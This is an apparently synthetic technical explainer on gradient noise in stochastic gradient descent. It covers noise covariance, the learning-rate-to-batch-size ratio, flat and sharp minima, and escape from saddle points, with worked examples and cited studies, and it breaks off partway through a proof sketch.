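# Gradient noise in stochastic gradient descent: escape from flat regions and its effect on generalisation

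## Where gradient noise comes from, and what counts as a flat region

Nearly every large neural network today is trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) or one of its variants. A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training changes the parameters a little at a time until the network's outputs match a set of examples. Working out the best change from all the examples at once is slow, so SGD uses a few examples picked at random, which gives each change some random error called gradient noise.

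This noise is a side effect of making training faster, but many researchers think it is also useful. It may help training leave places where progress has stopped, and it may lead to networks that make fewer mistakes on new data. These two claims are easy to confuse, partly because "flat" has a different meaning in each.

### The update and its error

Write ℓᵢ(θ) for the loss on training example i. This is a number, usually zero or more, that measures how far the model's output with parameters θ falls from the right answer. The training loss is the average over all N examples:

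L(θ) = (1/N) Σᵢ ℓᵢ(θ)

The gradient ∇L(θ) is the list of slopes of L, one for each parameter. It points in the direction of steepest increase, so a small step the opposite way lowers the loss. Full-batch gradient descent repeats that step over and over, with a learning rate η that fixes its size:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η ∇L(θₜ)

Each step costs a pass through all N examples. SGD instead draws a batch of B examples at random and uses the average gradient over the batch. (Strictly, the name belongs to the case B = 1 and larger batches make it "mini-batch" SGD, but most authors now use "SGD" for both.) The batch gradient equals the full gradient plus a remainder ξₜ, which gives

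θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η [∇L(θₜ) + ξₜ]

The remainder ξₜ is the gradient noise. *Stochastic Training Is Not Necessary for Generalization* (Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues, 2021) splits the update the same way, apart from a change of sign. When B = N, the noise is zero and the update is full-batch gradient descent. In single-pass training, where each example appears once, the natural reference is the average gradient over the data distribution, and the noise is the deviation from that average.

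The noise comes from the choice of examples, so even a dataset without errors produces it. The noise averages to zero over all the batches one could draw at a given θ.

### Four examples worked through

Suppose we fit a model with one parameter θ to four targets, y = 1, 2, 3 and 6, with loss (θ − yᵢ)²/2 on example i. The gradient on example i is θ − yᵢ, so at θ = 0 the four gradients are −1, −2, −3 and −6. Their mean is −3, which is the full gradient, and their variance is (4 + 1 + 0 + 9)/4 = 3.5.

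With batches of two, averaging two independent draws halves the variance to 1.75 if the same example can be drawn twice (sampling with replacement). If the two examples must differ (sampling without replacement), there are six possible pairs, with mean gradients of −1.5, −2, −2.5, −3.5, −4 and −4.5, and the variance is about 1.17. In general, the variance without replacement is the variance with replacement multiplied by (N − B)/(N − 1), where N is the dataset size and B is the batch size. The factor is 2/3 here, but 0.997 for a dataset of 50,000 and a batch of 128, so the sampling method then hardly changes the size of the noise in any one step.

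Sampling without replacement matters more across steps. As Geiping and colleagues describe, training usually goes through the whole dataset without replacement, then starts again. Each pass is called an epoch. In the example, if the first batch has targets 1 and 2, its gradient is −1.5, an error of +1.5. The second batch must then have targets 3 and 6, which give a gradient of −4.5 and an error of −1.5. The errors within an epoch cancel exactly if θ is fixed, but in real training they cancel only roughly because θ changes between batches.

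With η = 0.1, full-batch descent goes from θ = 0 to θ = 0.3 in one step. SGD with two different examples lands between 0.15 and 0.45, so it always moves in the right direction. The noise does little harm this early in training because the full-batch gradient is large compared with it.

At θ = 3, the minimum of L, the individual gradients are 2, 1, 0 and −3. Their mean is zero, so full-batch descent stops, but their variance is still 3.5 because one parameter cannot fit four different targets. A batch with targets 1 and 2 moves θ down to 2.85, and a batch with 3 and 6 moves it up to 3.15, so SGD with a constant learning rate never settles at the minimum. *Online vs Batch for Non-Linear Networks*, a set of lecture notes by Genevieve Orr, lists this bouncing near the bottom as the main drawback of noisy updates.

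If the model has four parameters, one for each target, the drawback disappears. Every example then has zero loss at the minimum. Since the loss on an example cannot go below zero, its gradient there must also be zero, and so must the gradient of every batch. A model that fits every example exactly therefore has no gradient noise at its minimum. Some common losses only approach zero as the fit improves, and the noise then fades without vanishing. The strength of the noise can thus depend heavily on the current parameter values. The one-parameter example does not show this, because a change in θ shifts all four gradients by the same amount.

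With more than one parameter the noise also has a direction, and a covariance matrix Σ takes the place of the variance.

### Saddle points, plateaus and minima

The gradient describes slope. To describe shape one needs the Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Garrigos and Gower (2023), in *Handbook of Convergence Theorems for (Stochastic) Gradient Methods*, give the standard facts: for a twice-differentiable loss with d parameters, H is a symmetric d × d matrix and has d real eigenvalues. Each eigenvalue λᵢ is the curvature of the loss along one of d perpendicular directions. Near a point θ* where the gradient is zero, a critical point, a move of distance vᵢ along each of these directions changes the loss by about

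½ Σᵢ λᵢ vᵢ²

The signs of the eigenvalues therefore classify the critical points. If all are positive, the loss rises in every direction and θ* is a minimum. If some are positive and others negative, θ* is a saddle point. *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization* (Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues, 2014) uses the surface 5x² − y² as its standard example of a saddle. The other examples in the table are equally small.

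| Kind of place | Example | What lies around it |
|---|---|---|
| Saddle point | 5x² − y² at (0, 0) | The loss rises along x and falls along y; the eigenvalues are 10 and −2 |
| Plateau | 1/(1 + e^θ) near θ = −10 | The loss is 0.99995 and the slope about −0.00005; low ground lies far to the right |
| Shallow minimum | (θ² − 1)² + 0.3θ near θ = 0.96 | A wall 0.7 high separates it from a minimum 0.6 lower, near θ = −1.04 |
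| Sharp minimum | 50θ² at θ = 0 | Curvature 100; a move of 0.1 raises the loss by 0.5 |
| Flat minimum | 0.005θ² at θ = 0 | Curvature 0.01; a move of 0.1 raises the loss by 0.00005 |

A plateau need not contain a critical point. In the table's example, the slope is never zero and full-batch descent always moves in the right direction, but with η = 0.1 it takes about 220,000 steps to get from θ = −10 to θ = 0. Plateaus often surround saddle points. Near a saddle, the gradient along each direction is λᵢvᵢ, so the steps are tiny where the downhill curvature is weak. Dauphin and colleagues point out that a run stalled in this way can look exactly like one stuck in a local minimum.

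Shallowness and flatness are also different properties. A minimum is shallow if training has to climb only a low barrier to get out, and flat if the loss rises slowly near the bottom. A minimum can therefore be narrow and shallow, or wide and deep.

Sharpness means the largest eigenvalue of H unless an author specifies another measure. This single number is a less crude summary of millions of curvatures than it may seem, because few of them are large in real networks. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, report that studies of trained networks consistently find a few large eigenvalues separated from a broad mass close to zero. Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016), in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, sampled the loss around the sharp minima in their experiments and found that it rose steeply only within a small subspace, for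 instance 5% of the whole space, so even a sharp minimum is flat in most directions.

The term "flat region" has two senses. In work on optimisation it usually means a plateau or the area around a saddle, where the loss is still high and training has stalled, so the aim is to leave. In work on generalisation it usually means a flat minimum, where the loss is low and stays low over a wide area, and many authors think training should end up there. The gradient is near zero in both, and most of the curvatures may be as well. The two differ in how high the loss is and whether a way down remains. A statement such as "noise helps SGD with flat regions" could therefore mean that noise drives training out of plateaus and saddles or that it brings training into flat minima.

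### Models with many exact fits

Most modern work on gradient noise concerns overparameterised models. *An Even More Optimal Stochastic Optimization Algorithm* (2021) describes these as models with many more parameters than training examples, so that many parameter settings would reach zero training loss. According to *Stochastic Gradient/Mirror Descent* (2018), these exact fits typically form a surface of m − n dimensions, where m is the number of parameters and n the number of examples. For a network with a million parameters and 50,000 examples, the surface would have 950,000 dimensions.

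Such a surface can arise with only two parameters, a and b, and one training example. Let the model predict the product ab, let the target be 1, and let the loss be (ab − 1)²/2. Every point on the curve ab = 1 is an exact fit. The Hessian there has one eigenvalue of zero, for motion along the curve, and another of a² + b², for motion across it. The second eigenvalue is the sharpness, so the minima range from flat to sharp, with sharpness 2 at (1, 1) and about 100 at (10, 0.1). The origin is a saddle point with loss ½, and training stalls near it because the slope is very small.

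Huang and Deng write that the lowest points of the loss in highly overparameterised networks typically form connected sets, and they prefer the image of wide valleys that run into one another. The usual drawing of separate bowls, one wide and one narrow, leaves out these connections, which may allow a move from a sharp minimum to a flat one without any increase in loss.

Training loss is zero for every exact fit, so it cannot rank them, but they differ in their error on new data. The generalisation gap is the error on new data minus the error on the training data, so for an exact fit it equals the error on new data. (Keskar and colleagues use the same phrase for the drop in test accuracy when training uses large batches instead of small ones.) Some feature of the training procedure must determine which exact fit a run reaches. If that feature tends to favour one type of solution without an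 explicit term for it in the loss, researchers call the effect implicit regularisation. Gradient noise is one possible cause.

### The argument from noise to generalisation

The common case for the benefits of gradient noise has three premises:

1. Noise moves training out of bad places, namely saddle points, plateaus and shallow minima.
2. Noise makes training more likely to end in a flat minimum than in a sharp one.
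3. Flat minima generalise better than sharp ones.

If noise favours flat minima and flat minima generalise, then noise improves generalisation. This inference does not need the claim that noise helps the parameters escape bad places, which concerns how quickly and how far the training loss falls. Noise could speed up the escape from saddle points without affecting the final choice of minimum. Keskar and colleagues link the claims through a single mechanism, in which noise pushes the parameters out of the basins of sharp minima until they reach a basin wide enough to hold them.

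Flat minima are expected to generalise better because new data give a slightly different loss surface from the training data. If the surface shifts sideways by 0.1, the loss rises by 0.5 at the sharp minimum in the table and by almost nothing at the flat one. This argument assumes that the shift is equally large at both minima, which the training loss does not guarantee. Keskar and colleagues give a related argument, taken from Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's 1997 work. The parameters at a flat minimum can be rounded off without raising the loss much, so they take fewer digits to write down, and by the principle of minimum description length simpler models should generalise better.

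These ideas are older than deep learning. Smith, Elsen and De (2020), in *On the Generalization Benefit of Noise in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, trace the belief that SGD generalises better than full-batch descent to a 1993 chapter by Tom Heskes and Bert Kappen and to practical advice from Yann LeCun and co-authors. That advice comes from *Efficient Backprop* (Le Cun, Bottou and colleagues, 1998), a collection of tricks for training networks. Geiping and colleagues note that it covers the idea that stochastic training can escape local minima. In *Stochastics of on-line backpropagation*, a short paper on a small network with five training examples, Heskes observed that the noise is weak at the best minima, where the network gets all five right, and much stronger at the poor local minima, where it gets one wrong. Noise of constant strength, such as an experimenter might add by hand, would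 be equally strong at both.

In 2016 Keskar and colleagues described the poor generalisation of sharp minima as well known. *Numerical Calabi-Yau metrics from holomorphic networks* (2020), a string theory paper in which physicists train networks to approximate the geometry of curved spaces, uses the same argument to justify small batches. It gives all three premises in a few lines and adds that the reasons are "not completely sorted out".

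Whether flatness improves generalisation remains unsettled. Huang and Deng call the link between the two a widely discussed heuristic. *Implicit Regularization and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2026) presents experiments consistent with the view that gradient noise leads to flat minima, which in turn improve generalisation. It also offers another explanation for the same results, which is that a good match between the model and the structure of the data might produce both flat minima and low test error, without either causing the other.

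## How large the noise is and in which directions it acts

### The covariance of a batch gradient

The covariance matrix Σ records the strength of the gradient noise in every direction:

Σ = meanᵢ [(∇ℓᵢ − ∇L)(∇ℓᵢ − ∇L)ᵀ]

Here meanᵢ is the average over all N training examples. For a unit vector u, uᵀΣu is the variance of the single-example slopes along u.

A batch gradient is the average of B single-example gradients. If the examples are drawn independently, the covariances of their gradients add, so the sum has covariance BΣ, where Σ is the covariance of a single-example gradient. Dividing the sum by B divides its covariance by B², so the batch gradient has covariance Σ/B. The typical size of the error therefore falls as 1/√B, and halving it takes a batch four times as large.

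Draws without replacement are not quite independent. The deviations of all N gradients from their mean add up to zero, so after one draw the remaining examples lean slightly the other way. The covariance between two different draws is −Σ/(N − 1). A batch contains B(B − 1) ordered pairs of different draws, and its average has covariance

(1/B²) [BΣ − B(B − 1)Σ/(N − 1)] = (Σ/B) · (N − B)/(N − 1)

This formula applies the correction factor from the four-target example to every direction at once. *Three Factors Influencing Minima in SGD* (Jastrzębski, Kenton and colleagues, 2017) gives the noise covariance in the equivalent form (1/B − 1/N)K, where K is Σ with N − 1 instead of N as the divisor. The simpler Σ/B is accurate when B is much smaller than N.

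Many analyses also assume that the noise has a bell-shaped Gaussian distribution, because averages of many independent numbers tend towards one. Smith and Le (2017), in *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, checked this for one randomly chosen weight of a small, untrained network. The distribution of that weight's gradient across single images had two peaks. When the gradient was averaged over batches of 30 images, the distribution had one peak and a slight skew, so the assumption looked reasonable at that batch size.

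### Why η/B measures noise strength

A larger learning rate moves the parameters further downhill in each step, so noise should be compared over the same amount of descent. Two steps with learning rate η move the parameters about as far as one step with learning rate 2η. The errors in the two small steps are independent, so their covariances add to about twice that of one small step, whereas the double step doubles a single error and so multiplies its covariance by four. The last column of the table applies this comparison to the four-target example, starting from θ = 0 with η = 0.1, B = 1 and sampling with replacement.

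| Update | Average move | Covariance of the move | Four-target example: average, variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two steps, rate η, batch B | about −2η∇L | about 2η²Σ/B | 0.57, 0.063 |
| One step, rate 2η, batch B | −2η∇L | 4η²Σ/B | 0.60, 0.140 |
| One step, rate 2η, batch 2B | −2η∇L | 2η²Σ/B | 0.60, 0.070 |

For the same amount of descent, doubling the learning rate doubles the noise covariance, and doubling the batch size as well cancels the increase. The noise covariance over k steps is kη²Σ/B, which equals (kη) · (η/B) · Σ. For a fixed amount of descent kη, the strength of the noise therefore depends on η and B only through their ratio η/B, the noise scale. The small mismatch in the example arises because the gradient changes between the two small steps. The argument ignores this change, so it holds only when the steps are small.

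In the limit of small steps, SGD turns into a stochastic differential equation, an equation for continuous motion under a steady force and random kicks:

dθ = −∇L dt + √(η/B) Σ^(1/2) dW

W is a random walk in continuous time, and time t is the number of steps multiplied by η. Jastrzębski and colleagues point out that all runs with the same η/B approximate the same equation in discrete steps. The learning curves of these runs should therefore coincide when plotted against epochs. Many practitioners also use momentum, which adds a fraction m of the previous move to each new one. In Smith and Le's derivation, momentum replaces η with η/(1 − m) in the noise scale, so the common choice m = 0.9 multiplies the noise scale by ten.

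### The tests of 2017

Smith and Le tested the ratio by training a network with one layer of 800 hidden units on 1,000 MNIST images of handwritten digits. At a fixed learning rate, test accuracy peaked at an intermediate batch size. The best batch size grew in proportion to the learning rate across two orders of magnitude, as expected if the noise scale sets the position of the peak. Above a learning rate of about 3, the peak accuracy fell quickly, which they attribute to steps too large for the continuous equation.

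"A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent" writes the noise scale as ηN/B because it sums the training losses instead of averaging them. The factor N doesn't affect comparisons between runs on the same dataset. Across datasets of different sizes, it implies that the best batch size should grow in proportion to N, which held once N exceeded about 20,000.

Jastrzębski and colleagues compared whole learning curves for VGG11, an image-recognition network, trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The curve for a learning rate of 0.001 and a batch size of 128 nearly coincided with the curve for values five times as large. Cycling the learning rate at a fixed batch size also gave nearly the same curve as cycling the batch size at a fixed learning rate. Earlier work had suggested raising the learning rate with the square root of the batch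 size, but raising it in proportion to the batch size gave a closer match.

They also tested how far the match holds by multiplying a learning rate of 0.1 and a batch size of 50 by the same factor. Performance stayed similar up to a limit and then differed, more so with a smaller training set. The continuous approximation fails when steps are large, and the assumption of independent draws fails when the batch is a sizeable part of the dataset.

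### Where the ratio stops working

Sclocchi and Wyart (2023), in *On the different regimes of stochastic gradient descent*, mapped these limits over a grid of batch sizes and learning rates. They trained a perceptron (a model whose output is a weighted sum of its inputs) on artificial data, a fully connected network to tell even MNIST digits from odd ones, and a convolutional network to tell animals from other objects in CIFAR-10. For each run they measured how strongly the trained network's outputs agreed with the correct labels on test data, and the maps for all three models had the same regions.

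| Regime | Where it occurs | What sets the measured agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Noise-dominated | Small batches, with η/B large enough | The ratio η/B |
| First-step-dominated | Batches above a critical size, with large η | η alone |
| Gradient descent | Small η | Neither η nor B |

Sclocchi and Wyart derived the boundaries for the perceptron. Gradient noise adds weight in directions that carry no information about the label, in proportion to η/B. To classify every training example correctly despite this, the useful weight must grow to about (η/B)N^γ, where the exponent γ is larger for tasks with more examples close to the boundary between the classes. The first step creates a useful weight of about η. If B is larger than N^γ, that is already more than (η/B)N^γ, so the ratio η/B no longer matters. The noise becomes irrelevant when η/B is small compared with the margin, the distance by which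 the loss requires each output to be on the correct side.

The critical batch size therefore grows slowly with the dataset. For the fully connected network on MNIST, it grew roughly as N^0.2 with a small margin and N^0.4 with a large one, so 16 times as much data raised it by a factor of 1.7 or 3. Sclocchi and Wyart also explain the influence of N differently from Smith and Le. They argue that more data requires larger weights to fit every example, not that it increases the noise itself.

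The derivation strictly applies only to the perceptron. With a large margin, deep networks did not build up their agreement with the labels in the first few steps, although the regimes still seemed to be present. Stopping training early removed most of the effect of η and B on test error in the large-margin convolutional network. Sclocchi, Geiger and Wyart (2023) add in *Dissecting the Effects of SGD Noise in Distinct Regimes of Deep Learning* that stronger noise can raise or lower test performance, depending on the training regime.

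The curvature sets another limit. Take one direction with curvature λ and noise variance σ², the same curvature for every example, and a run that has settled around the minimum. Each step multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηλ and adds an error of variance η²σ²/B. The variance of the parameter settles at

(η/B) · σ² / [λ(2 − ηλ)]

When ηλ is small, the bracket is about 2λ, and the spread depends on η and B only through their ratio. As ηλ approaches 2, the spread grows without limit, whatever the batch size. The continuous equation gives 2λ at every learning rate, so it misses this instability. Schmid and Murray (2026), in *Stochastic learning flow*, trace the difference to a term of order ηλ² in the equation for the parameter covariance, which the continuous approximation drops. They note that networks under full-batch training typically operate with ηλ close to 2 in the steepest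 direction, so the dropped term is not small in practice.

Batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales the signals inside a network using averages over the batch, also breaks the derivation, because it makes the gradient on one example depend on the others in its batch (*The Effect of Network Width on Stochastic Gradient Descent and Generalization*, 2019). Jastrzębski and colleagues used batch normalisation in some of their experiments and still found a fairly close match, so the ratio can remain a useful guide where its derivation fails. For batches of up to about 1,000 on ImageNet, a much larger image collection, the same 2019 paper finds that the learning rate with the best test accuracy lies within the range where the noise scale works.

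### Noise is stronger where the loss is high and the surface is steep

The noise scale multiplies Σ, which has its own structure. For squared loss, most of that structure follows from a short calculation that Wu, Wang and Su (2022) use as the starting point of *The alignment property of SGD noise and how it helps select flat minima*.

Write f(xᵢ; θ) for the model's output on example i, and rᵢ = f(xᵢ; θ) − yᵢ for its error. The loss is ℓᵢ = rᵢ²/2. Write gᵢ for the gradient of the output, which is the list of changes in f(xᵢ; θ) per unit change in each parameter. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss is rᵢgᵢ. Since rᵢ² = 2ℓᵢ, the covariance is

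Σ = meanᵢ [2ℓᵢ gᵢgᵢᵀ] − ∇L∇Lᵀ

Two approximations simplify this. The small-gradient approximation drops ∇L∇Lᵀ, on the grounds that the full gradient is small compared with the gradients on single examples. The decoupling approximation treats the loss on an example as unrelated to its output gradient, so that the average of the product becomes the product of the averages:

Σ ≈ 2 · meanᵢ [ℓᵢ] · meanᵢ [gᵢgᵢᵀ] = 2L · G

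G is the average outer product of the output gradients. The Hessian is

H = G + meanᵢ [rᵢ ∇²f(xᵢ; θ)]

At an exact fit, every rᵢ is zero and H equals G, so close to an exact fit the variance of the noise along a direction is about 2L times the curvature in that direction. The noise is largest in the directions of highest curvature and shrinks as the loss falls. If the loss falls by a factor of 100 while G stays the same, the standard deviation of the noise falls by a factor of 10.

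The four-target example shows when the small-gradient approximation works. The output is θ itself, so every gᵢ is 1 and G = 1. At the minimum, θ = 3, the loss is 1.75 and 2L · G gives 3.5, the exact variance. At θ = 0, the loss is 6.25 and the formula gives 12.5, although the variance is still 3.5. The excess of 9 is the square of the full gradient, which is too large to neglect that early in training.

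The decoupling approximation can fail more badly. Suppose the output gradient is (3, 0) for half the examples and (0, 1) for the other half, so the loss has nine times as much curvature along the first parameter as along the second. Suppose also that the model fits the first half exactly, while its errors on the second half are +1 and −1 equally often. The first half then has zero loss gradient, so all the noise lies along the second parameter, the flatter direction, whereas the formula puts most of it along the first.

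Wu and colleagues therefore replace the formula with a weaker condition that one can measure. They use three numbers:

- α is the cosine of the angle between Σ and G, with each matrix treated as one long list of numbers. It equals 1 if the two have the same shape.
- β is the overall size of Σ divided by the size of 2L · G.
- μ is the product αβ. A value of μ well above zero means that the noise is substantial in the steep directions, relative to the loss.

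If Σ = 2L · G exactly, all three equal 1. In the example with two halves, α is 0.11 and μ only 0.02.

Real networks are much closer to the formula than to that example. Wu and colleagues measured α close to 1 throughout training in linear, random-feature, fully connected and convolutional models. In the convolutional network, μ at the end of training fell only from about 1.05 to 1.0 when they made the network more than a hundred times larger. For VGG and ResNet networks on the full CIFAR-10 training set, μ was clearly positive and nearly independent of size. The losses on individual examples were far from uniform, but the lengths of the output gradients (measured using G) varied little, which Wu and colleagues prove is enough to keep the noise aligned. They also prove that μ is at least 1 everywhere for linear networks with Gaussian inputs and unlimited data.

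α can be near 1 even when the noise doesn't match the curvature in the flat directions, because the largest entries dominate the cosine. For example, if G has curvatures of 100 and 1, and Σ has variances of 100 and 10, the variance in the flat direction is ten times what a perfect match would give, yet α is still 0.996.

Noise raises the loss far more when it is aligned with the curvature. Near an exact fit, the noise in one step raises the expected loss by (η²/2B) times the trace of HΣ, which is the sum of curvature times noise variance over the principal directions. Suppose a network has a million parameters, with 20 equally steep directions and the rest flat. Noise that follows the curvature then raises the loss 50,000 times as much as noise with the same total variance spread evenly over all directions, because most of the evenly spread noise falls in flat directions. Wu and colleagues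 use this larger increase to bound how sharp a minimum can be if SGD is to remain there.

### Is the noise proportional to the Hessian?

Many papers treat Σ as a fixed multiple of H, often for classifiers trained with cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct label. Jastrzębski and colleagues assumed Σ = H for the last phase of training and listed conditions under which this holds approximately.

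The reasoning starts from an identity. For cross-entropy, the Hessian is the average outer product of the single-example gradients minus a remainder R:

H = meanᵢ [∇ℓᵢ∇ℓᵢᵀ] − R, with R = meanᵢ [∇²p(yᵢ|xᵢ) / p(yᵢ|xᵢ)]

At a minimum the full gradient is zero, so the average outer product is Σ. If the labels also occur with exactly the frequencies the model predicts, the remainder averages to the second derivative of the sum of all the probabilities. That sum is always 1, so its second derivative is zero. R is therefore zero, and Σ = H.

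Zhang, Yang and Tu (2026) object in *On the Superlinear Relationship between SGD Noise Covariance and Loss Landscape Curvature* that trained networks violate the condition on the labels. Each training image has one fixed label, so the predicted probabilities match the data only if the model gives that label a probability of exactly 1. A standard classifier can do this only with infinitely large weights, and all its gradients would then be zero.

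A classifier with two classes and a single score illustrates the size of the error. If it gives the correct label a probability of 0.99, the slope of the loss with respect to the score is −0.01 and its square is 0.0001. The curvature is 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099, which is 99 times the squared slope. At a probability of 0.999 it is 999 times the squared slope, so the ratio grows as the fit improves.

Zhang and colleagues also point out that Σ and H have different units. Multiplying the loss by 10 multiplies H by 10 but Σ by 100, so no fixed constant can relate them. The factor relating them could still change with the loss, as in 2L · H. Measurements are needed to determine whether Σ and H have the same shape at a given point in training.

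#### An alternative based on single-example curvature

Zhang and colleagues propose that Σ follows the average *square* of the single-example Hessians. Write hᵢ for the Hessian of ℓᵢ. The ordinary Hessian is H = meanᵢ[hᵢ], and their result is approximately

Σ ∝ meanᵢ [hᵢ²]

They derive it for one fully connected layer with weights W, in four steps:

1. Gradient noise comes from replacing some training examples with others. Pair each example with a similar one of the same class, so that the swap changes the layer's input from a to a + Δa.
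2. Find the smallest change in the weights that would have the same effect on the layer's output. It is ΔW = (WΔa)aᵀ/|a|².
3. A small change in the weights changes the gradient by the Hessian times that change. The difference between the two examples' gradients is therefore about hᵢ multiplied by ΔW, written as a vector.
4. Average the outer products of these differences. If the equivalent weight changes are about equally large in all directions, the result is proportional to the average of hᵢ².

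The units now match because the constant of proportionality is the variance of the weight changes. The derivation requires close pairs of examples, small gradients late in training and weak correlations between the samples, but not a particular loss or an exact fit.

Squaring gives extra influence to examples with high curvature, so Σ can be more concentrated in the steep directions than H is. To measure this, Zhang and colleagues fitted a power law where the noise variance along a principal direction of H is proportional to λ^γ, with λ the curvature in that direction. (This γ is unrelated to the exponent for the critical batch size.) In theory, γ lies between 1 and 2 if no single-example Hessian has negative eigenvalues. They fitted γ within one layer of about 2,500 weights, over the steepest few hundred to 1,500 directions. The ranges below cover tasks with three, six and ten classes.

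| Data and network | γ with squared loss | γ with cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 0.96–1.07 | 1.14–1.22 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 0.98–1.03 | 1.31–1.38 |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected | 1.00–1.12 | 1.27–1.51 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 1.00–1.04 | 1.08–1.10 |

For squared loss, the exponent is close to 1, which agrees with Σ ≈ 2L · G near a good fit. A few values fall slightly below the theoretical minimum, so the bound holds only approximately. The proportionality argument was made for cross-entropy, but every exponent for that loss is above 1. With an exponent of γ = 1.5, a direction with 100 times the curvature of another has 1,000 times the noise variance.

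The two losses differ because of how curvature varies between examples. With both, each single-example Hessian has one eigenvalue much larger than the rest. With squared loss, the size of that eigenvalue hardly depends on the direction of its eigenvector, so squaring it multiplies the noise by about the same factor in every direction and γ stays near 1. With cross-entropy, the larger eigenvalues tend to have eigenvectors along the steep directions of H, so those directions receive a disproportionate share of the noise. Zhang and colleagues tested this by replacing the large eigenvalues with their average. This hardly changed the results for squared loss, but γ dropped towards 1 for cross-entropy. It is still unknown why cross-entropy creates this correlation.

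These networks are small, and each exponent describes a single layer rather than the whole model. In one network with four hidden weight matrices, the exponent was smaller for layers closer to the output, and several layers taken together do not necessarily follow a single power law. Zhang and colleagues expect similar behaviour in transformers, the networks used in current language models, but did not test them.

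### Little noise in the flat directions

If the power law also holds in flatter directions than the fits cover, a direction with 10,000 times less curvature than another has typical noise 100 times smaller at γ = 1 and 1,000 times smaller at γ = 1.5. The pull back towards the minimum is also weaker there, so the parameters can still drift away from it. At γ = 1 the two effects cancel, and Jastrzębski and colleagues derive the same eventual spread in every direction. But reaching that spread takes roughly 1/(ηλ) steps, or about 100,000 steps when the learning rate η is 0.1 and the curvature λ is 0.0001.

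In a valley of equally good solutions, the noise can have no component along the valley floor. This happens in the earlier model with output ab if it is trained on many examples, with targets yᵢ scattered around an average of 1. The best solutions still lie on the curve ab = 1. The gradient on example i is (ab − yᵢ) times the vector (b, a), which points straight across the valley at every point on the curve. Every batch therefore pushes the parameters across the valley, not along it toward the flatter minima.

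The saddle point at the origin is a more extreme case. Since a and b are both zero there, the gradient is zero on every example and there is no noise, even though the loss is high and the surface curves downwards along a = b. The approximation H ≈ G fails, since G is zero while H has eigenvalues of 1 and −1. Σ cannot be proportional to H at any saddle, because H has a negative eigenvalue there and a variance cannot be negative. SGD that starts exactly at the origin stays there, and if it starts nearby, the noise is proportional to its distance from the saddle.

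## Leaving a saddle point

A training run rarely lands exactly on a saddle point, but it can pass close to one, where the slope is so small that full-batch gradient descent hardly moves. Gradient noise can shorten the delay by pushing the parameters towards lower loss. The time saved depends on how close the run comes to the saddle and whether any of the noise lies along a direction in which the loss falls.

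### How a small displacement grows

Suppose the loss near a saddle falls along one direction with curvature −0.1. Let v be the displacement along that direction from the ridge, where v = 0. The loss changes by −0.05v² and its slope is −0.1v. With a learning rate of η = 0.1, each step of gradient descent adds 0.01v, so the displacement grows by 1% a step:

vₜ = 1.01ᵗ v₀

A run that starts exactly on the ridge has v₀ = 0 and never leaves. If it starts at v₀ = 10⁻⁶ instead, it moves only 10⁻⁸ on the first step and needs about 1,390 steps to reach a distance of 1. Over the first 925 of those steps the loss falls by only 0.000005, so the loss curve looks flat.

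For a general curvature −κ, each step multiplies v by 1 + ηκ. The number of steps needed to reach a distance D is therefore

t = ln(D/v₀) / ln(1 + ηκ) ≈ ln(D/v₀) / (ηκ)

Because of the logarithm, starting ten times closer to the ridge always adds the same number of steps, which is about 230 here.

Now add gradient noise with standard deviation s along the falling direction, drawn independently at each step. The average of v² then grows by a factor of (1 + ηκ)² per step and also gains η²s² from the noise. Balsubramani (2026), in *Exact information accounting for SGD methods*, derives the same growth and noise terms as part of a general account of SGD, without claiming a faster escape rate than earlier work. Solving the recursion gives

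mean(vₜ²) + a² = (1 + ηκ)²ᵗ (v₀² + a²), with a² ≈ ηs²/(2κ)

The noise thus acts like an extra starting displacement a. With s = 0.1, a is about 0.07, and the root-mean-square displacement reaches 1 after about 270 steps, even when the run starts exactly on the ridge.

| Starting displacement | Steps to distance 1, no noise | Steps to distance 1, noise of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | never | 270 |
| 10⁻¹² | 2,780 | 270 |
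| 10⁻⁶ | 1,390 | 270 |
| 0.001 | 690 | 270 |
| 0.1 | 230 | 210 |

Noise saves a lot of time only when the run would otherwise start at a distance from the ridge much smaller than a. The first 100 steps contribute 86% of a², and after that the slope has more influence than the noise. If the noise is Gaussian, the random pushes nearly cancel in about 8% of runs. This leaves those runs at less than a tenth of the typical distance from the ridge, and they need at least 230 more steps.

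The escape time depends only weakly on the strength of the noise. Since s² is inversely proportional to the batch size B, a² is proportional to the noise scale η/B. Making the batch 100 times larger therefore reduces a by a factor of ten, but raises the escape time only from about 270 steps to 500.

Dudukalov, Logachov and colleagues (2025), in *Convergence, Sticking and Escape*, prove a sharp version of this result in one dimension, where the falling direction of a saddle looks like the top of a hill. For the loss −v²/2 and a start at distance η from the top, the threshold for escape is (1/2η) ln(1/η) steps, or about 230 steps for η = 0.01 and 3,450 for η = 0.001. As η shrinks, a run clearly shorter than the threshold is still at the top, while a clearly longer one has left. The threshold agrees with the formula above, and the result requires the noise to have finite variance but not to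 be Gaussian.

### Random starts without noise

These calculations need a direction of strictly negative curvature. A *strict saddle* is a critical point where the Hessian has at least one negative eigenvalue. This definition includes local maxima, as *First-order Methods Almost Always Avoid Saddle Points* (2017) points out. The origin is a strict saddle of 5x² − y² but not of x² − y⁴, because the second surface has zero curvature along y there, although the loss still falls in that direction.

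Lee, Simchowitz and colleagues (2016), in *Gradient Descent Converges to Minimizers*, proved that full-batch gradient descent from a random start has zero probability of converging to a given strict saddle. The argument has three steps:

1. Close to the saddle, each step multiplies the displacement along a direction of curvature λ by 1 − ηλ. Displacements shrink where λ is positive and grow where it is negative. A run can therefore converge to the saddle only if it has no displacement at all along the falling directions.
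2. Real losses are not exactly quadratic. The stable manifold theorem, a result about dynamical systems, shows that the nearby points that never leave still lie on a surface with fewer dimensions than the whole space. Such a surface has zero volume.
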